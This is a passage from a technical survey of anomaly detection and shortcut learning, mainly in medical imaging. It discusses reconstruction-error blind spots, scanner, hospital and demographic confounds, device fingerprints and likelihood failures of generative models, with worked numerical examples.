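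Whether brightness is a spurious cue depends on the detector's task. On FLAIR it is a real sign of disease, and a program that only had to outline multiple sclerosis lesions could reasonably use it. But anomaly detectors are attractive in medicine mainly because they might find diseases they weren't trained on, and a brightness rule can't do that. Meissen and colleagues point out that Alzheimer's disease shrinks regions of the brain, which changes its shape, and that comparing pixels won't reliably reveal this change.

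### A dark lesion that scores below healthy tissue

A small example shows the weakness. Suppose ordinary tissue in a T2-weighted scan has a brightness of 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a lesion has darkened one pixel to 0.30. The autoencoder correctly rebuilds the pixel as healthy tissue, at 0.43, so the error is |0.30 − 0.43| = 0.13.

Elsewhere, a narrow, healthy, fluid-filled fold has a brightness of 0.90, with ordinary tissue at 0.45 on both sides. If the blurring amounts to averaging three neighbouring pixels, the fold's brightness becomes (0.45 + 0.90 + 0.45)/3 = 0.60, an error of 0.30. The healthy fold scores more than twice as high as the lesion. A threshold of 0.2 flags only the fold, and a threshold low enough to catch the lesion flags both. If the researcher keeps only positive errors, the lesion scores zero and can't be detected at any threshold.

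A bright lesion at 0.85 would score 0.42 and outrank the fold. With these numbers, a lesion has to be brighter than 0.73 or darker than 0.13 to do so, and everything in between is a blind spot. In general, let h be the healthy brightness at the lesion, x the actual brightness, e the reconstruction error there, and e′ the reconstruction error at some healthy pixel. The healthy pixel outranks the lesion whenever

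|e′| > |x − h − e|

Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, tested how well residual error detects anomalies of different brightness in T2-weighted scans of healthy young adults. They painted a disc with a radius of 20 pixels somewhere in each brain and varied its brightness. To imitate an autoencoder that always removes the anomaly but blurs the rest, they used a blurred copy of the original healthy scan as the reconstruction. Even slight blurring made discs with a brightness between about 0.2 and 0.6 much harder to detect. Average brain brightness was 0.446, so this range covered most normal tissue.

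They then changed the texture and left the brightness nearly the same. In one version they randomly shuffled the pixels inside the disc, which destroys the anatomy there. Detection was about as poor as for a plain grey disc of average brightness. A person would notice the scrambled patch at once, but the pixel-by-pixel error hardly distinguishes it from a smooth one.

Meissen and colleagues repeated the experiment with trained models to test whether sharper reconstructions would help. When the models were given the healthy scan to rebuild, those with larger codes did slightly better. When they were given the scan with the disc in it, as they would be in practice, those with larger codes did worse because they also rebuilt the disc. The performance of the model with the sharpest output dropped the most.

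These anomalies were artificial discs on one kind of greyscale scan, and Meissen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't represent every disease. They also suspect that the problem is milder in colour images, because such methods work well on industrial defects. A defect that matches the surface in one colour channel may differ from it in another.

### Copying, blurring and printed text on X-rays

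In *What do we learn?* (2022), published in 2023 as *What Do AEs Learn?*, Bercea, Rueckert and Schnabel trained several kinds of autoencoder on chest X-rays and then gave them pictures of other things, such as hands, heads and handwritten digits. The autoencoder with a spatial code reproduced these foreign images well, which a model of chests shouldn't be able to do. Its AUROC for telling them from chest X-rays was still between 0.92 and 1.0. Bercea and colleagues suggest that differences in brightness range or background may explain the high scores. If so, a simple rule could probably have told the images apart too.

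The harder test used healthy and diseased chest X-rays, which look much more alike. The same type of autoencoder scored an AUROC of only 0.559 for COVID-19, barely above chance, because it copied the diseased regions along with everything else. A variational autoencoder, which keeps its codes close to a simple probability distribution, blurred the ribs and scored 0.448. When Bercea and colleagues varied the network's depth, shallow networks copied the disease, while deep ones removed it but also lost the fine detail that makes a healthy X-ray look healthy.

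*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) records an objection to the claim that autoencoders simply copy their input. Cai and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small enough code prevents copying. This solves only part of the problem, since the models with the smallest codes in the X-ray experiments were the ones that produced blurred reconstructions.

Bercea and colleagues proposed a model that first rebuilds a typical healthy chest and then bends it to fit the patient, with limits on how far it may bend. Its AUROC was 0.868 for COVID-19 and 0.839 for other lung opacities. In the healthy X-rays with the highest scores, they found printed text, doctors' annotations and implanted devices. The errors on these were often much larger than on small areas of disease.

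Here, acquisition artefacts caused false alarms in an anomaly detector, although this was in a test set. Bercea and colleagues suggest removing such images from the test or adding a separate classifier to recognise them. Cleaning the test set would measure more fairly how well the model has learned what lungs look like, but it would make the score less informative for a hospital, where X-rays carry text and some patients have pacemakers.

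A rival method, the denoising autoencoder, did better on COVID-19, with an AUROC of 0.951. It learns to remove artificial noise from healthy images, in the hope that it will also remove disease. Bercea and colleagues think much of its advantage comes from copying text and devices instead of flagging them, so the higher score may not reflect better detection of disease. It also missed a case in which disease had whitened almost the whole left lung, because such a large change did not resemble the noise.

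### Lesions that are not bright

*Denoising Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2022) reports state-of-the-art tumour detection and good results on lesions, but those lesions are bright, so the test can hide a weakness in detecting subtler ones. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) acknowledges that reconstruction error may suit a large haemorrhage but work poorly for ischaemia, where the loss of blood supply changes the brightness only subtly. It suggests training detectors directly on artificial anomalies as an alternative.

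*Evaluation of pseudo-healthy image reconstruction for anomaly detection with deep generative models* (2024) measured how dark an anomaly has to be for a model to detect it. The researchers took PET scans of healthy people, which show how much sugar each part of the brain consumes, and artificially lowered consumption in the regions that Alzheimer's disease affects. The drop became detectable at around 25%. Smaller drops were hidden by the model's ordinary reconstruction errors. A 25% drop is about the average difference between healthy people and patients in a dataset that includes very early cases, so the model would presumably miss many of the milder cases.

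Other researchers used T1-weighted MRI, where lesions are not usually bright. Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2023) introduced a "reversed" autoencoder designed to produce realistic images of healthy brains. It raised AUROC from 73.1 to 89.4 on a scale of 100 and found 86.0% of local lesions, compared with 52.6% for the previous best method.

Their larger study asks more directly whether a model has learned what a healthy brain looks like. Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues, in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025), score the reconstructions themselves, in three ways:

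- how closely the model rebuilds healthy scans it has not seen before, judged by a measure of visual similarity
- whether its reconstructions of diseased scans, taken as a group, move closer to a set of healthy scans
- whether it changes the diseased region and leaves the rest alone

The last of these is the most useful against copying. If H is the similarity between scan and reconstruction in healthy regions, and A the similarity in diseased ones, the score is the harmonic mean of H and H − A:

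2H(H − A) / (H + (H − A))

A model that copies everything may have H = A = 0.99, which gives it a score of 0. A model with H = 0.9 and A = 0.3 scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.72.

Bercea and colleagues compared 14 models. In one dataset, the plain autoencoder detected 25 of 171 abnormalities and none of the 26 masses, while the best model, AutoDDPM, detected 159 abnormalities and all 26 masses. AutoDDPM is a diffusion model, which adds noise to a scan and then removes it step by step. It masks only the regions likely to be abnormal, so healthy tissue stays intact. Across all 14 models, high scores on the three measures together went with better detection. Among the five weakest models, however, those with better reconstructions detected less, as Baur and colleagues had found earlier.

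The count of 159 somewhat overstates the model's performance, because an abnormality counted as detected if the model flagged at least 10% of the pixels in a box around it. The F1 score, a stricter measure that also penalises false alarms, was 41.5 out of 100. On a second dataset, of stroke lesions, the best average Dice score was about 0.22, and no model exceeded 0.09 on the smallest lesions. Models that tended to raise false alarms near the skull were also credited with detecting clouded sinuses, although an expert found no visible disease in the scans with that label.

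Sixteen radiologists also rated real and generated brain scans without knowing which was which. Their ratings of realism and image quality agreed closely with the first measure, and their ratings of health agreed somewhat less closely with the second. The blinded format prevented them from testing the third measure, which requires seeing the scan and its reconstruction side by side.

The main results don't include a brightness threshold, which would have been easy to add. Bercea and colleagues show in their supplement that healthy and diseased pixels overlap substantially in brightness in both datasets, so a threshold would probably do poorly. The improvement from 25 detections to 159 is therefore much better evidence of learned anatomy than any of the FLAIR scores.

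### What one detector flagged in 225 patients

Overlap scores give little indication of what a radiologist would have to look at. In *An anomaly detection approach to identify chronic brain infarcts on MRI*, van Hespen, Zwanenburg and colleagues (2021) examined everything their detector flagged. A chronic infarct is an old injury in which brain tissue died from lack of blood. On FLAIR scans it can appear as a dark patch with a bright ring, so it is hard to identify by brightness alone.

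The detector was trained on small patches of T1-weighted and FLAIR scans from patients without infarcts. It compresses a patch into 100 numbers, rebuilds the patch from them, and compresses the result again. The anomaly score comes from the difference between the two sets of numbers, not from differences between pixels. In 2021, Meissen and colleagues mentioned this detector as one that can find anomalies that aren't bright.

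The detector found 374 of 553 infarcts (68%) in stored scans from 225 patients, all of whom had infarcts. The ones it missed were mostly tiny, and those it found made up 97.5% of the total infarct volume. But it raised 1,953 flags in all, nearly nine per patient. A neuroradiologist sorted the flags that did not match a known infarct.

| What the detector flagged | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White matter hyperintensity | 865 | 44.3% |
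| Normal tissue | 563 | 28.8% |
| Known infarct | 374 | 19.2% |
| Image artefact, such as patient movement | 115 | 5.9% |
| Infarct missed in the original reading | 26 | 1.3% |
| Blood vessel, calcification or bone | 10 | 0.5% |

The 26 new infarcts are the strongest evidence for the approach because nobody had marked them and a second reader agreed they were there. Many were in places that radiologists may overlook, such as the cerebellum and the topmost slices.

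A general screening tool should arguably report white matter hyperintensities, since they are real abnormalities. For a tool meant to find infarcts, they are false alarms, and only about one flag in five is useful. The 678 flags on normal tissue and image artefacts, three per patient, are wrong for either purpose. Most of the flagged normal tissue lay where brain meets fluid.

van Hespen and colleagues also looked for the training patches most similar to the infarcts the detector had missed. These often showed normal folds or the boundary between tissue and fluid. A small infarct filled with fluid looks much like a healthy fold, so its score stays low. This is an ordinary failure to tell two similar things apart and needs no spurious cue to explain it. The study doesn't compare the detector with a simple rule, and a brightness threshold would find many of the white matter hyperintensities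 too. It also has no patients without infarcts in the test, so it can't say how many flags a healthy person would get.

### One line of code for sensor data

Factories also apply anomaly detectors to sensor readings such as temperature, pressure and vibration. In 2021 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh tested simple rules on the popular benchmarks for such data, in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress*. They found that a single line of code with basic operations could solve many of the published problems, and they called such problems trivial.

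A typical one-line rule flags any reading that differs from the previous one by more than a set amount. If a temperature runs 20.1, 20.0, 20.2 and then jumps to 35.0, a limit of 10 degrees catches the jump. Catching the same jump is very little evidence that a neural network is a good detector. Wu and Keogh chose their rules knowing the correct answers, so the rules are not finished detectors that would work on new machines, but they still show that such problems can't separate a good detector from a crude one.

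Wu and Keogh's other main finding is that anomalies tend to lie near the end of a recording, which they call run-to-failure bias. This happens because engineers often record a machine until it breaks down. A detector that flagged the last reading of every recording would often be right without using the sensor values.

If a recording has 1,000 readings and the anomaly covers readings 901 to 950, using each reading's number as its anomaly score gives an AUROC of 900/950, or about 0.95. This is because each anomalous reading outranks the 900 normal readings before it and falls below only the 50 after it. A real detector could gain the same advantage by accident if its score drifts upwards as a machine warms up or a sensor ages. Cutting the recordings off at random points before the failure, and adding recordings of machines that never failed, would show how much of its AUROC came from the drift.

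Wu and Keogh also criticised wrong labels and test recordings with unrealistically many anomalies, and released the UCR Anomaly Archive as a replacement. It has 250 recordings, each with a stretch of normal data for training and exactly one anomaly in the rest. A detector outputs one location per recording, which is scored as either right or wrong.

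## Scanner, hospital and patient group as hidden cues, 2023 to 2026

In many of Wu and Keogh's sensor recordings, the position of a reading was enough to find the anomaly. Medical imaging tests have a similar weakness when their healthy images come from one hospital and their diseased ones from another. A detector can then score well by telling the hospitals apart, a problem known as source confounding. All the studies below used stored images, and several concern ordinary classifiers rather than anomaly detectors.

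### When the collection gives the answer away

Suppose a detector is trained on healthy scans from hospital A, and scans from hospital B have slightly different noise. The noise raises the anomaly score and disease has no effect on it, so all scans from A score between 10 and 30 and all scans from B score between 60 and 80. The detector gets an AUROC of 1.0 when the healthy test scans come from A and the diseased ones from B, but only about 0.5 when both come from B.

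Many tests fall somewhere in between. If a detector can do nothing except recognise the foreign collection, then

AUROC = 1/2 + (d − h)/2

where d is the share of diseased test images that come from the foreign collection, and h is the same share for healthy images. With d = 0.9 and h = 0.3 the AUROC is 0.8, which would pass for a respectable result. Testing within one collection makes d and h equal, so the advantage disappears.

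Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, point out that most experiments with medical anomaly detectors have taken healthy and diseased images from separate sources, because many public datasets lack healthy people. They also cite a study in which polyp detectors still performed excellently after the researchers removed the polyps from the error maps, so the scores must have come from something else in the images.

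*MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of medical anomaly detectors, documents such a cue in Hyper-Kvasir, a collection of images from inside the digestive tract. Unlike the healthy images, most diseased ones have a black thumbnail or no thumbnail in one part of the picture, which has nothing to do with disease. *MedIAnomaly* rejects this dataset as too easy, along with OCT2017, a set of retinal scans. An earlier benchmark, *BMAD* (2023), builds one of its six tests from OCT2017 and another from two collections of liver scans. Pooling collections isn't a fault in itself, but users of such a test should check that the healthy and diseased test images come from each source in equal proportions.

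Images from a single hospital can also contain a scanner cue. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to find tumours in breast MRI from one university hospital. They chose the training and validation images so that every image with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every image without one came from a 3-tesla scanner (tesla measures magnetic field strength). Two network designs reached 99% accuracy on the validation images, but 52% and 55% on test patients chosen at random. The same designs reached 77% and 79% when trained on fewer images without the link to the scanner.

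The validation images had the same flaw as the training images, so the 99% score did not reveal it. Looking at the images wouldn't have revealed it either, since Won and colleagues found that the two scanners' images look the same to the eye. When they tied tumours to the patients' ethnicity instead, test accuracy was still 72% and 71%, which shows that the scanner was a much stronger cue.

### An Alzheimer's detector trained only on white women

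Bercea and colleagues measured source confounding in an anomaly detector. They trained a variational autoencoder on 434 brain scans of healthy white women, all from Siemens scanners, and tested whether they could use its reconstruction error to detect Alzheimer's disease. They then varied the make of scanner, the patients' sex and their race, one at a time.

They ran two tests for each change. One compared the patients with healthy people like those in the training set, which is common practice, and the other with healthy people from the patients' own group. The table gives the AUROC on a scale from 0 to 100.

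| Patients | Healthy scans in group | Alzheimer's scans | Against healthy white women, Siemens | Against healthy people from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women, Siemens | 122 | 131 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| White women, Philips | 171 | 73 | 50.3 | 54.7 |
| White women, GE | 70 | 36 | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| White men, Siemens | 480 | 188 | 86.7 | 61.7 |
| Black women, Siemens | 103 | 16 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
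| Asian women, Siemens | 18 | 8 | 65.1 | 73.6 |

The detector, which was trained on women, seemed far better at finding Alzheimer's disease in men than in women when patients were compared with healthy women, as is common practice. Its AUROC for men fell from 86.7 to 61.7 when male patients were compared with healthy men instead. Healthy men had larger reconstruction errors than healthy women, so much of the high score came from telling men from women. For Philips scanners, the common practice gave the lower score, so mixing sources can also understate a detector's ability.

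The same-group column shows whether the detector itself gets worse, and the evidence for that is weaker. The AUROC dropped by ten points on Philips scanners, by three points for men and not at all on GE scanners. It dropped by eight points for Black women, but that group has only 16 Alzheimer's scans, which gives a 95% margin of about 16 points either way by the usual approximation, and the Asian group is even smaller.

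Bercea and colleagues put more weight on the area under the precision-recall curve, which they consider more reliable when one class is rare. It fell from 64.8 in the original group to 38.4 for men and 15.1 for Black women. But a random ranking would score roughly the percentage of diseased scans in the test, which was 52% in the original group, 28% for men and 13% for Black women. Much of the decline would therefore have happened with any detector. A fair comparison would require the same share of diseased scans in each group.

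The study did not vary age, but examined it afterwards as a possible explanation for the larger errors in men, together with the volumes of the whole brain, the hippocampus and the fluid-filled ventricles. Some of these measures correlated with the errors in men. However, men had larger errors than women even where the two groups overlapped in age and volume, so the cause remains unknown.

A later benchmark suggests that the difference between men and women isn't limited to one autoencoder. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers, 2025) found that every detector it compared rated male brains as more anomalous than female ones. The detectors also tended to overestimate anomalies in older healthy volunteers, probably because brains change with age. Age had no effect on how well they outlined tumours. The most accurate detectors in this benchmark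 were also among the least biased.

### How the training mix changes false alarms

Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, trained detectors only on images labelled as normal from three large public collections of chest X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training set from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images the same. They did the same for old and young patients and, in one collection, for Black and white patients. Half the test patients in each group were ill. The study covers 1,560 trained models.

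A group that is rare in training is likely to get higher anomaly scores, because the detector has seen few normal examples of it. Calculating AUROC separately for each group may not reveal this. Suppose women are the rare group. Two healthy men score 10 and 30, and two ill men score 25 and 45. The women's scores are all 10 points higher: 20 and 40 for the healthy women, 35 and 55 for the ill women. Within each group, the ill patient scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75 for both. Yet a threshold of 35 flags one of the two healthy women and neither of the healthy men.

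Meissen and colleagues therefore introduced the subgroup AUROC. It combines the true positive rate for all patients with the false positive rate for one group, which amounts to

subgroup AUROC = P(score of a random ill patient > score of a random healthy member of the group)

The ill patients in the example score 25, 35, 45 and 55. They outrank the healthy men in seven of eight pairs and the healthy women in six of eight, so the subgroup AUROC is 0.875 for men and 0.75 for women.

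In the experiments, this measure rose almost in a straight line with a group's share of the training set. The correlation was 0.98 for sex and 0.97 for age, but only 0.68 for race. Going from no women to only women raised the women's figure by about 0.09. The corresponding rise for men was about 0.05. If a is a group's result when it is absent from training and b its result when it makes up the whole training set, then at a share q the result is approximately

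(1 − q)a + qb

Predictions made this way were off by about 0.006 on average for sex and age, so a developer could train two models and estimate the results for every mix in between. A second type of detector showed the same straight-line pattern.

Training on equal numbers of men and women did not equalize performance. In the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a balanced training set gave a subgroup AUROC of 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. The gap between the sexes was smallest when the training set was 70% female in one collection, 80% female in another, and entirely female in the NIH collection. With the main detector, balanced training left no significant difference by race.

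The disadvantages of sex and age could also add up. With the ordinary patient mix of a Boston hospital, the gap between men and women was 0.042 among the young and 0.085 among the old, so older women did worst. Women were at a disadvantage in these chest X-rays, whereas the brain detectors rated men as more abnormal, so correcting for sex in the same direction everywhere would be a mistake.

Part of the measured gap may come from the labels, which software extracted from radiology reports. Meissen and colleagues warn that such labels are least reliable for the oldest patients. They also suggest that disease may be harder to detect in some groups. A separate threshold for each group could offset some of the difference in false alarms, but the hospital would need to know each patient's group and have enough images from each group to set its threshold.

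### COVID-19 and printed text on X-rays

The studies above show that the patient group or scanner affects the scores, but they don't identify the pixels responsible. In the medical half of their 2024 study, Kauffmann and colleagues traced a cue to particular regions of the image. They studied an ordinary classifier built on a representation, the list of features that a previously trained network computes from an image.

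The network was PubMedCLIP, a version of the general-purpose model CLIP adapted to radiology. CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, without diagnostic labels. To imitate the early pandemic, when COVID-19 images were scarce, Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 older NIH X-rays, all negative, with a GitHub collection of 342 positive and 193 negative images pooled from several sources. They then trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's features.

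The test set had 70 positive images, all from GitHub, and 70 negative ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 88.6%. The errors on the negative images were very uneven.

| Negative test images | Number | Flagged as COVID-19 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| GitHub | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| All | 70 | 10 | 14% |

The overall rate of 14% depends more on the mix of negative images than on the classifier. With only NIH negatives, it would have been 0%, and the classifier would have appeared to make no errors on healthy patients. The 40% rate is uncertain because it comes from 25 images, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 59%.

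A classifier that recognised only the source collection, calling every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative, would have been right for 2,824 of the 2,992 training images, or 94%. On the test set, it would catch all 70 positives and wrongly flag the 25 GitHub negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 82%. The actual classifier scored 88.6%, which is only modestly better. Within the GitHub images, where recognising the source is no better than chance, the actual classifier reached 75.2%, so it had learned something beyond the source, though not necessarily signs of disease.

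To find out what PubMedCLIP's features responded to, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation from one image to two. If Φₖ(x) is the value of feature k for image x, the similarity of two images is

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

BiLRP divides each feature's value in each image among that image's regions. For every pair of regions, one from each image, it then multiplies the two shares of each feature and adds up the products over all features to get the pair's contribution.

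Suppose X-rays A and B each have two regions, printed text and lungs, and we compare them using two features. The first feature is 4 in A (3 from the text, 1 from the lungs) and 5 in B (4 from the text, 1 from the lungs). The second comes entirely from the lungs and is 2 in A and 1 in B. The similarity is 4 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 22. Text paired with text contributes 3 × 4 = 12, over half of the total. Lungs paired with lungs contribute 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and text in one image paired with lungs in the other contributes the remaining 7.

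In the real X-rays, BiLRP showed that pairs of COVID-19 images were similar largely because both contained printed text or similar annotations. This affects the classifier because its output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images. Ordinary heatmaps of the classifier also highlighted annotations, which were consistently in the upper right corner of the negative images. GitHub's negative images had different annotations from NIH's, which would explain why the classifier misclassified the GitHub images so often.

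Kauffmann and colleagues didn't report retesting the X-rays with the text removed, but they ran a comparable experiment with photographs of trucks and the original CLIP. When they added a logo like the one common in pictures of garbage trucks to every test image, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. In more than half of the errors, the classifier called another kind of truck a garbage truck. This supports the view that CLIP-family models respond to text, but it doesn't show how many of the ten false alarms came from text.

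An anomaly detector built on PubMedCLIP might inherit the cue. The squared distance between two feature lists contains the same similarity:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(u)‖² = ‖Φ(x)‖² + ‖Φ(u)‖² − 2 Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(u)

A detector fitted to healthy NIH X-rays could therefore score a healthy X-ray from elsewhere as unusual because it lacks the marks found in the NIH images. This is an inference, since Kauffmann and colleagues did not build such a detector. It could be tested directly by fitting one to the NIH images and scoring healthy X-rays from other hospitals with and without their text painted over.

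### From unequal errors to their cause

The researchers discovered the 40% false positive rate because they knew which collection each image belonged to. Calculating error rates separately for each scanner, hospital or patient group is the simplest diagnostic of this kind, but it can only find differences between recorded groups. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) compares recorded groups with groups that an algorithm found automatically in chest X-rays. Classifier accuracy was around 90% for most of the automatically found groups but below 60% for some, and the recorded groups did not reveal these weak ones.

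Unequal error rates also don't prove that a model uses the group as a cue. In older patients, for example, a disease may look different, or doctors may label it less reliably. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to separate these explanations, which was tested on ordinary classifiers.

Their network has one set of features and two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. During training they can strengthen the signal from the age output so that the features carry more information about age, or reverse it so that the features carry less. They trained 125 models with different settings, then froze each model's features and measured how well a new output could predict age from them. If the models with less age information are also fairer, the unequal errors probably come from using age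 as a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues tried this on fluid around the lungs, using three versions of the training data. In the original data, patients with the condition were about three years older on average than those without it. The second version widened the gap to 11 years, and the third removed it. The correlation between the error in predicting age and the unfairness was −0.22 in the original data, −0.67 with the wider gap and 0.12 (not significant) in the balanced data. A negative correlation means that removing age information made the models fairer. The models trained with the wider gap also had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.90 against 0.88, so someone looking only at AUROC would have preferred them.

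The experiment also showed that finding age in a model's features is weak evidence that its performance depends on age. Among models that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of patient age when the training data was balanced, compared with 47% when it had the 11-year gap.

In a skin-disease classifier, performance on acne varied with age by up to 53% per decade, but changing the age information had no significant effect. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut did not cause the difference, which seems too firm. The correlation for acne, −0.18, just missed statistical significance, but it was hardly different from the −0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the lung data, which was only just significant.

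Shortcut testing can't be applied directly to anomaly detectors because it needs disease labels during training, and some detectors, such as PatchCore, don't train their features at all. An experimenter could still remove age or scanner information from the fixed features and check whether the groups' false positive rates move closer together.

### Traces of individual devices

Recording the make of scanner may not be enough, because two machines of the same model can leave different traces. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied four devices of one model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue emits in response. The devices differed in sensor noise, laser energy and broken sensors, and one of them produced ring-shaped patterns.

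Bender and colleagues then corrected the patient images in five steps, including filling in data for broken sensors and reducing the rings. Most of the visible differences disappeared, but a neural network could still identify which device had made an image, with an AUROC of 1.0. Using a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, it reached 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

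They also trained classifiers to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. In some training sets, the device was correlated with the disease. If both devices and both health groups are equally common, a correlation of 0.5 means that three-quarters of one device's images show patients, compared with a quarter of the other's. Classifiers trained at that strength did well when the test images had a similar correlation, but their AUROC fell sharply when it was weaker or reversed. With a perfect correlation in training, their predictions depended entirely on the device. Classifiers trained without any correlation gave stable results, even though the traces were still in the images.

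A device's fingerprint therefore harms a classifier only if it helps to predict the label. But if all of an anomaly detector's normal training images come from one device, the traces of a second device may look abnormal to it, whatever the proportion of sick patients on either device. Bender and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their figures are not error rates for detectors.

### Locating a cue that people cannot see

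A heatmap is hard to interpret when the cue is invisible. If it highlights the lower part of the lungs, the classifier may be responding to disease there or to some sign of the patient's sex. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by comparing three classifiers: the model under examination, one that predicts the patient's sex, and one that predicts the disease but was trained on data in which sex and disease were nearly unrelated.

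Their method, OSCAR, divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by how much each classifier's heatmaps highlight them across the whole test set. It then asks whether the examined model and the sex classifier rank the regions alike beyond what the balanced model would lead one to expect. With r for the correlation between two rankings, and E, S and B for the examined, sex and balanced models, this partial correlation is

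(r_ES − r_EB r_SB) / √((1 − r_EB²)(1 − r_SB²))

If r_ES = 0.8, r_EB = 0.5 and r_SB = 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.76, so most of the agreement between the examined model and the sex classifier remains after controlling for the balanced model. If r_ES is still 0.8 but the balanced model closely resembles both of the others, with r_EB = 0.9 and r_SB = 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.15. In that case, the examined model and the sex classifier agree mainly because all three models highlight the same parts of the image.

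Achara and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers on data in which 99.5% of the images showed either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the image. It moved towards zero as they added images that broke this pattern. The partial correlation was 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI, where nearly all the training scans with the disease came from men and nearly all the others from women.

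A simple classifier could also read the patient's sex from the features of one of the X-ray networks, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the strongly skewed training data and 0.91 for balanced data. As in the age experiments, the features contained this information whether or not the model relied on it.

The partial correlation is still indirect evidence. Two models can highlight the same region for different reasons, and the rankings depend on heatmaps, which have the weaknesses already described. OSCAR can locate a cue that people cannot see, but it needs a balanced training set for comparison and a suspected attribute to test, such as sex, scanner or hospital, recorded for each patient.

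## Fine image noise as a cue and the resizing experiment, 2024 to 2025

Image noise is another cue that people can hardly see, and hospitals and factories don't normally record how much of it an image contains. In 2024 Kauffmann and colleagues found that removing some of this noise made an anomaly detector miss defects. Earlier experiments on everyday photographs had shown that models trained only on normal images can score simpler images as more normal than their training images.

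### Higher likelihood for simpler images

A generative model learns to produce images like its training images. Some of these models can also calculate an image's density, p(x), which most anomaly detectors can only approximate. This density should be low for unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several such models on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and then tested them on SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers. The models assigned higher density to the house numbers than to the training images.

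The usual unit for density is bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits a model uses to encode each colour value, so a lower figure means a higher density. The Glow model averaged 3.46 bits on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on images of house numbers. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Under the model, a typical house-number image is therefore about 2³³⁰⁰ times as probable as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Averaging five separately trained models hardly changed this. Single-colour images had an even higher density, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

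Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by variance. In the simplest case, the model is a bell curve with mean μ and the same variance σ² in every dimension, so that

log p(x) = constant − ‖x − μ‖² / (2σ²)

If two sets of images have the same mean μ, the average of ‖x − μ‖² over each set is its total variance, and the set that varies less gets the higher density. Images of house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. The researchers derived a similar formula for a restricted version of Glow. They could also raise the density of either set by moving its pixel values towards mid-grey.

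Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured how simple an image is by how small a lossless compressor, such as PNG, could make it. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log density across 12 datasets was stronger than −0.9. As a detector of house numbers, Glow had an AUROC of 0.083, far worse than chance. They then subtracted the compressed size L(x) from the model's own cost, both in bits per dimension:

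S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Suppose the model needs 2.4 bits per value for a house number and the compressor needs 2.1, while for a photograph of a dog the model needs 3.5 and the compressor 4.5. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives scores of 0.3 for the house number and −1.0 for the dog, so the house number is now the more unusual image. With this correction, Glow's AUROC rose to 0.950 for house numbers, but only from 0.582 to 0.736 for CIFAR-100, another collection of everyday photographs.

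Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed a rival explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*: normal images need not lie where the density is highest. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. Their test therefore flags images whose density is unusually high or unusually low, and it succeeded in several of the difficult cases.

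The problem persists in newer models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models.

 

All these tests compared whole collections of pictures, not good products with defective ones.

### Splitting a score by pixel and frequency

The 2024 study by Kauffmann and colleagues, which also covers the PubMedCLIP case, examines D2Neighbors, the industrial detector that scores an image by its distance to stored normal images. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2025, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint. The detector takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from −1 to 1. Its score is a very soft minimum over the distances, set so that effectively a quarter of the training images contribute.

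They measured performance with F1, which is the Dice formula applied to whole images instead of pixels:

F1 = 2 × (defective images flagged) / (images flagged + defective images)

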